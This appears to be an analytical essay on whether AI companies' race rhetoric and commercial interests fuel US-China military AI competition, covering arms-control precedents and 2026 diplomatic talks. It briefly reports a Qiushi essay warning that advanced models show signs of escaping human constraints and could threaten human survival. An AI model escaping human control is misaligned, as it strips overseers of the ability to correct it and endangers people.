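Civilian models with military uses probably encourage a competitive build-up by making it harder for governments to agree on limits, and they may raise the risk of war by making military strength harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of it are imprecise. Each side might enter a crisis believing it would win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its networks. They also describe a fear that very advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would put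 a country's nuclear deterrent at risk. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would prevent this, but Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to fire.

### What Beijing heard

AI companies talk about a race with China mostly to get something from American lawmakers, but Chinese officials can read the same testimony and advertisements. If that makes them more hostile, it would have to happen roughly like this:

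1. A company tells lawmakers that China may win the AI race.
2. American officials repeat the claim in speeches and government plans.
3. Chinese officials notice, and conclude that the United States wants to dominate their country.
4. Beijing changes its policy, for instance by starting a state programme to build more powerful AI.
5. Washington takes that programme as proof that the company was right.

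Law professors Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race can be self-fulfilling in this way. Political scientists call the underlying problem a security dilemma. One country takes a step to protect itself, its rival sees the step as a threat and responds, and both end up less secure.

American officials have adopted the language of a race. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race", compares the contest to the space race. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the armed forces to put AI into a range of military systems, said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI with imperfectly aligned goals. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Altman had told American officials in 2017, apparently wrongly, that China had such a programme, but there is no evidence that the commission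 got the idea from him.

It is less clear that AI companies started the talk of an AI race. Transformer dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in the Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon called the contest at least as important as the space race. American talk of a race was therefore partly a response to China's plan, and AI developers were only some of the people who spread that talk.

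There is plenty of evidence that people in Beijing pay attention to what Americans say about AI. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that when Trump began to call the technology "super intelligence", the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "attaches importance" to the new term. On September 8, Axios wrote that three Anthropic researchers had warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity before the end of this decade. Two days later, a Chinese state news site carried a Global Times report about the warning, which is translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026).

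Those warnings were about the dangers of AI, not beating China, and Chinese reactions were mixed. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke in The Straits Times, says that China rebuffed what it saw as American "fearmongering" and was more worried about people using AI to damage society. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), also in The Straits Times, reports that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. In both cases, Chinese officials had formed their own view before the American warnings.

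### Whether Beijing changed course

There is much less evidence that race rhetoric changed Chinese policy. China's national plans still barely mention AGI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the main plan, the AI+ Initiative, closely matches how the Communist Party imagined the technology six years earlier. In the party newspaper, China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If the government had accepted the American idea of a decisive race, it would more likely have compared AI to the atomic bomb.

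The usual Chinese term for AGI also means general-purpose AI, so a Chinese official who promises to develop it may mean something less dramatic, closer to a useful tool for many industries.

The clearest sign of a change in tone came in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* under the name Qing Yuan (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. Thibodeau (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Thibodeau adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

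The essay suggests that Beijing fears AI more than it used to, but doesn't suggest that Beijing has decided to race. It calls for international rules that keep AI under human control while leaving room for innovation, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Qing Yuan doesn't call for a slowdown.

Qing Yuan also explains why trust between the major powers has declined, without naming American companies as a cause. Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" that treat AI as a security matter, impose round after round of export controls and set up exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, and argues that this makes cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment difficult. The essay mentions geopolitical narratives spreading into technology, but its specific complaints are about government actions.

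We should therefore be cautious about a Chinese participant's remark at the 2025 Shanghai conference that the Action Plan made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. That may have been true at the time, but about sixteen months later the party's own theory journal was discussing a threat to human survival, so American talk of a race had evidently not stopped such discussion.

Someone who thinks the rhetoric matters could answer that it does so through the policies it helps to produce. Beijing probably cares far more about losing access to chips than about an advertisement, but if the advertisement helps persuade Congress to restrict chips, the company has still contributed to the harm. This seems right, but it means that race rhetoric mainly encourages more hostile American policy. Its effect on a build-up is indirect and depends on a Chinese response that Chinese policy documents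 don't yet show.

Chinese companies may also change course before their government does. Thibodeau reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improving AI a very straightforward idea. These companies' managers follow American research and have commercial reasons to match it. A race between American and Chinese companies could become intense without the Chinese government having decided to join one.

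### What a limit on AI would cost the companies

Arms makers have rarely had to fear losing their whole business to a treaty, because a treaty usually covers one kind of weapon. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles eliminated the Pershing II, which Martin Marietta made, but the company still had other missiles and a large space business. Even a company that sells only to armed forces can be diversified if it makes several kinds of weapons.

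AI developers are less protected from arms control than classic arms makers are. Because military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, governments could limit both, for instance by capping the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Such a cap would apply directly to the models Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Investors expected to value Anthropic at $1.8 trillion or more, at least 22 times its October revenue run rate. That valuation only makes sense if revenue keeps growing quickly, which depends largely on better models.

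The cost of a limit to an AI developer would depend heavily on how long it lasted. Customers pay more for the best models, but competitors keep catching up. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead of the makers of cheap open-weight models. A shared pause of six weeks would cost it very little. Under a fixed ceiling lasting five years, its competitors could reach the ceiling too, and Anthropic would be selling roughly the same thing as companies that charge a fraction of its price. Google also earns money from advertising, so it would probably lose a smaller part of its business than Anthropic or OpenAI.

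This may help explain why the heads of leading AI companies could support slower development in autumn 2026 while Amodei still opposed a general pause. Their support is a serious objection to the idea that developers will sabotage arms control. The Nye Committee found no munitions company that had helped any proposal to limit arms, whereas several competing AI companies publicly backed a form of restraint. A limit could even save them some of the enormous cost of training each new model.

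But the slowdown they endorsed is much easier for them to accept than a treaty with China would be. Amodei wants to slow down while keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies, which preserves an American lead. Beijing would be very unlikely to sign an agreement on those terms, and an agreement it would sign might give Chinese developers time to catch up. We don't know how American companies would respond to such an agreement, because neither government has proposed one.

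The chemical industry offers a more hopeful precedent. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention allowed international inspectors into ordinary chemical plants. Companies feared losing trade secrets and pressed for limits on the inspections, but the treaty survived. The main American chemical trade association eventually supported ratification, partly because governments had ensured that companies would lose exports if the United States stayed out. Governments might give AI companies a similar incentive, for example by letting only companies from member countries buy advanced chips.

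The comparison is imperfect because the convention banned weapons that made up almost none of the industry's sales. A ceiling on advanced AI would be more like a rule against making better chemicals.

Companies can only block a treaty that governments would otherwise sign. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a former technology executive, says one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries is that China would keep going if America slowed down. If he is right, a real agreement may be possible, and companies that oppose it could do great harm. But Qing Yuan's essay contains no offer to slow down, even though it warns about human survival. For now, developers' interest in avoiding limits threatens to remove a possible check on a military build-up, though nobody knows whether it would have worked.

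### Governments' own reasons to compete

The United States and China would be rivals without any AI companies. They disagree about Taiwan, trade and military power in Asia, and each would worry about the other's technology whoever made it. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai, says that three successive American administrations have all assumed that China is their most important competitor in AI. An account from the same center traces the campaign against Chinese technology to the first Trump administration, which restricted exports to the telecoms company Huawei in 2019, when OpenAI and its competitors had little money and Anthropic did not exist.

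This objection is strong against the claim that race rhetoric created the rivalry, but weaker against the claim that it affected particular decisions, such as how tightly to restrict chips, where officials disagreed and companies lobbied on both sides.

It is even weaker against the effects of private spending and dual-use models, which depend on what companies build rather than what they say. Two governments that already distrust each other will compete over whatever technology is available. If private investors had not paid for Mythos, the National Security Agency would presumably still have looked for flaws in Chinese software, but more slowly and with more people. The rivalry gives governments a reason to use AI against each other, and the companies affect how much those governments can do with it.

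### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Race rhetoric did not make cooperation impossible, since the United States and China opened talks on AI in the same year that Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), they agreed to new talks on AI safety at their May summit in Beijing. After Xi visited the White House in September, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The two governments described the arrangement in nearly the same words, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

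The governments had already agreed in May to talk, before AI executives spent several weeks calling for slower development ahead of the September announcement. The executives may have added urgency, but Trump seems to have resisted their main point. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

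The agreements are modest. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to reveal. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue was also meant to share methods of testing models. This could run into the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe, because each country would learn about the other's weaknesses. Some former American officials told Chow that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is unlikely to make Beijing more open.

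Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, regardless of competition between the two countries. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, according to Thibodeau. The agreement is the kind that Vaynman and Volpe consider most feasible, since it limits what armies do, not what companies build. It is also hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's.

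Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In the same week, the two presidents took a small step that might reduce the risk of war. Developers who ask for tighter controls can therefore worsen relations in one respect without preventing governments from improving them in another.

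Nothing Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 restricts which models a company may train or sell. AI developers had little reason to oppose the talks, so their silence is poor evidence of how they would behave if the two governments began negotiating a limit on advanced AI itself.
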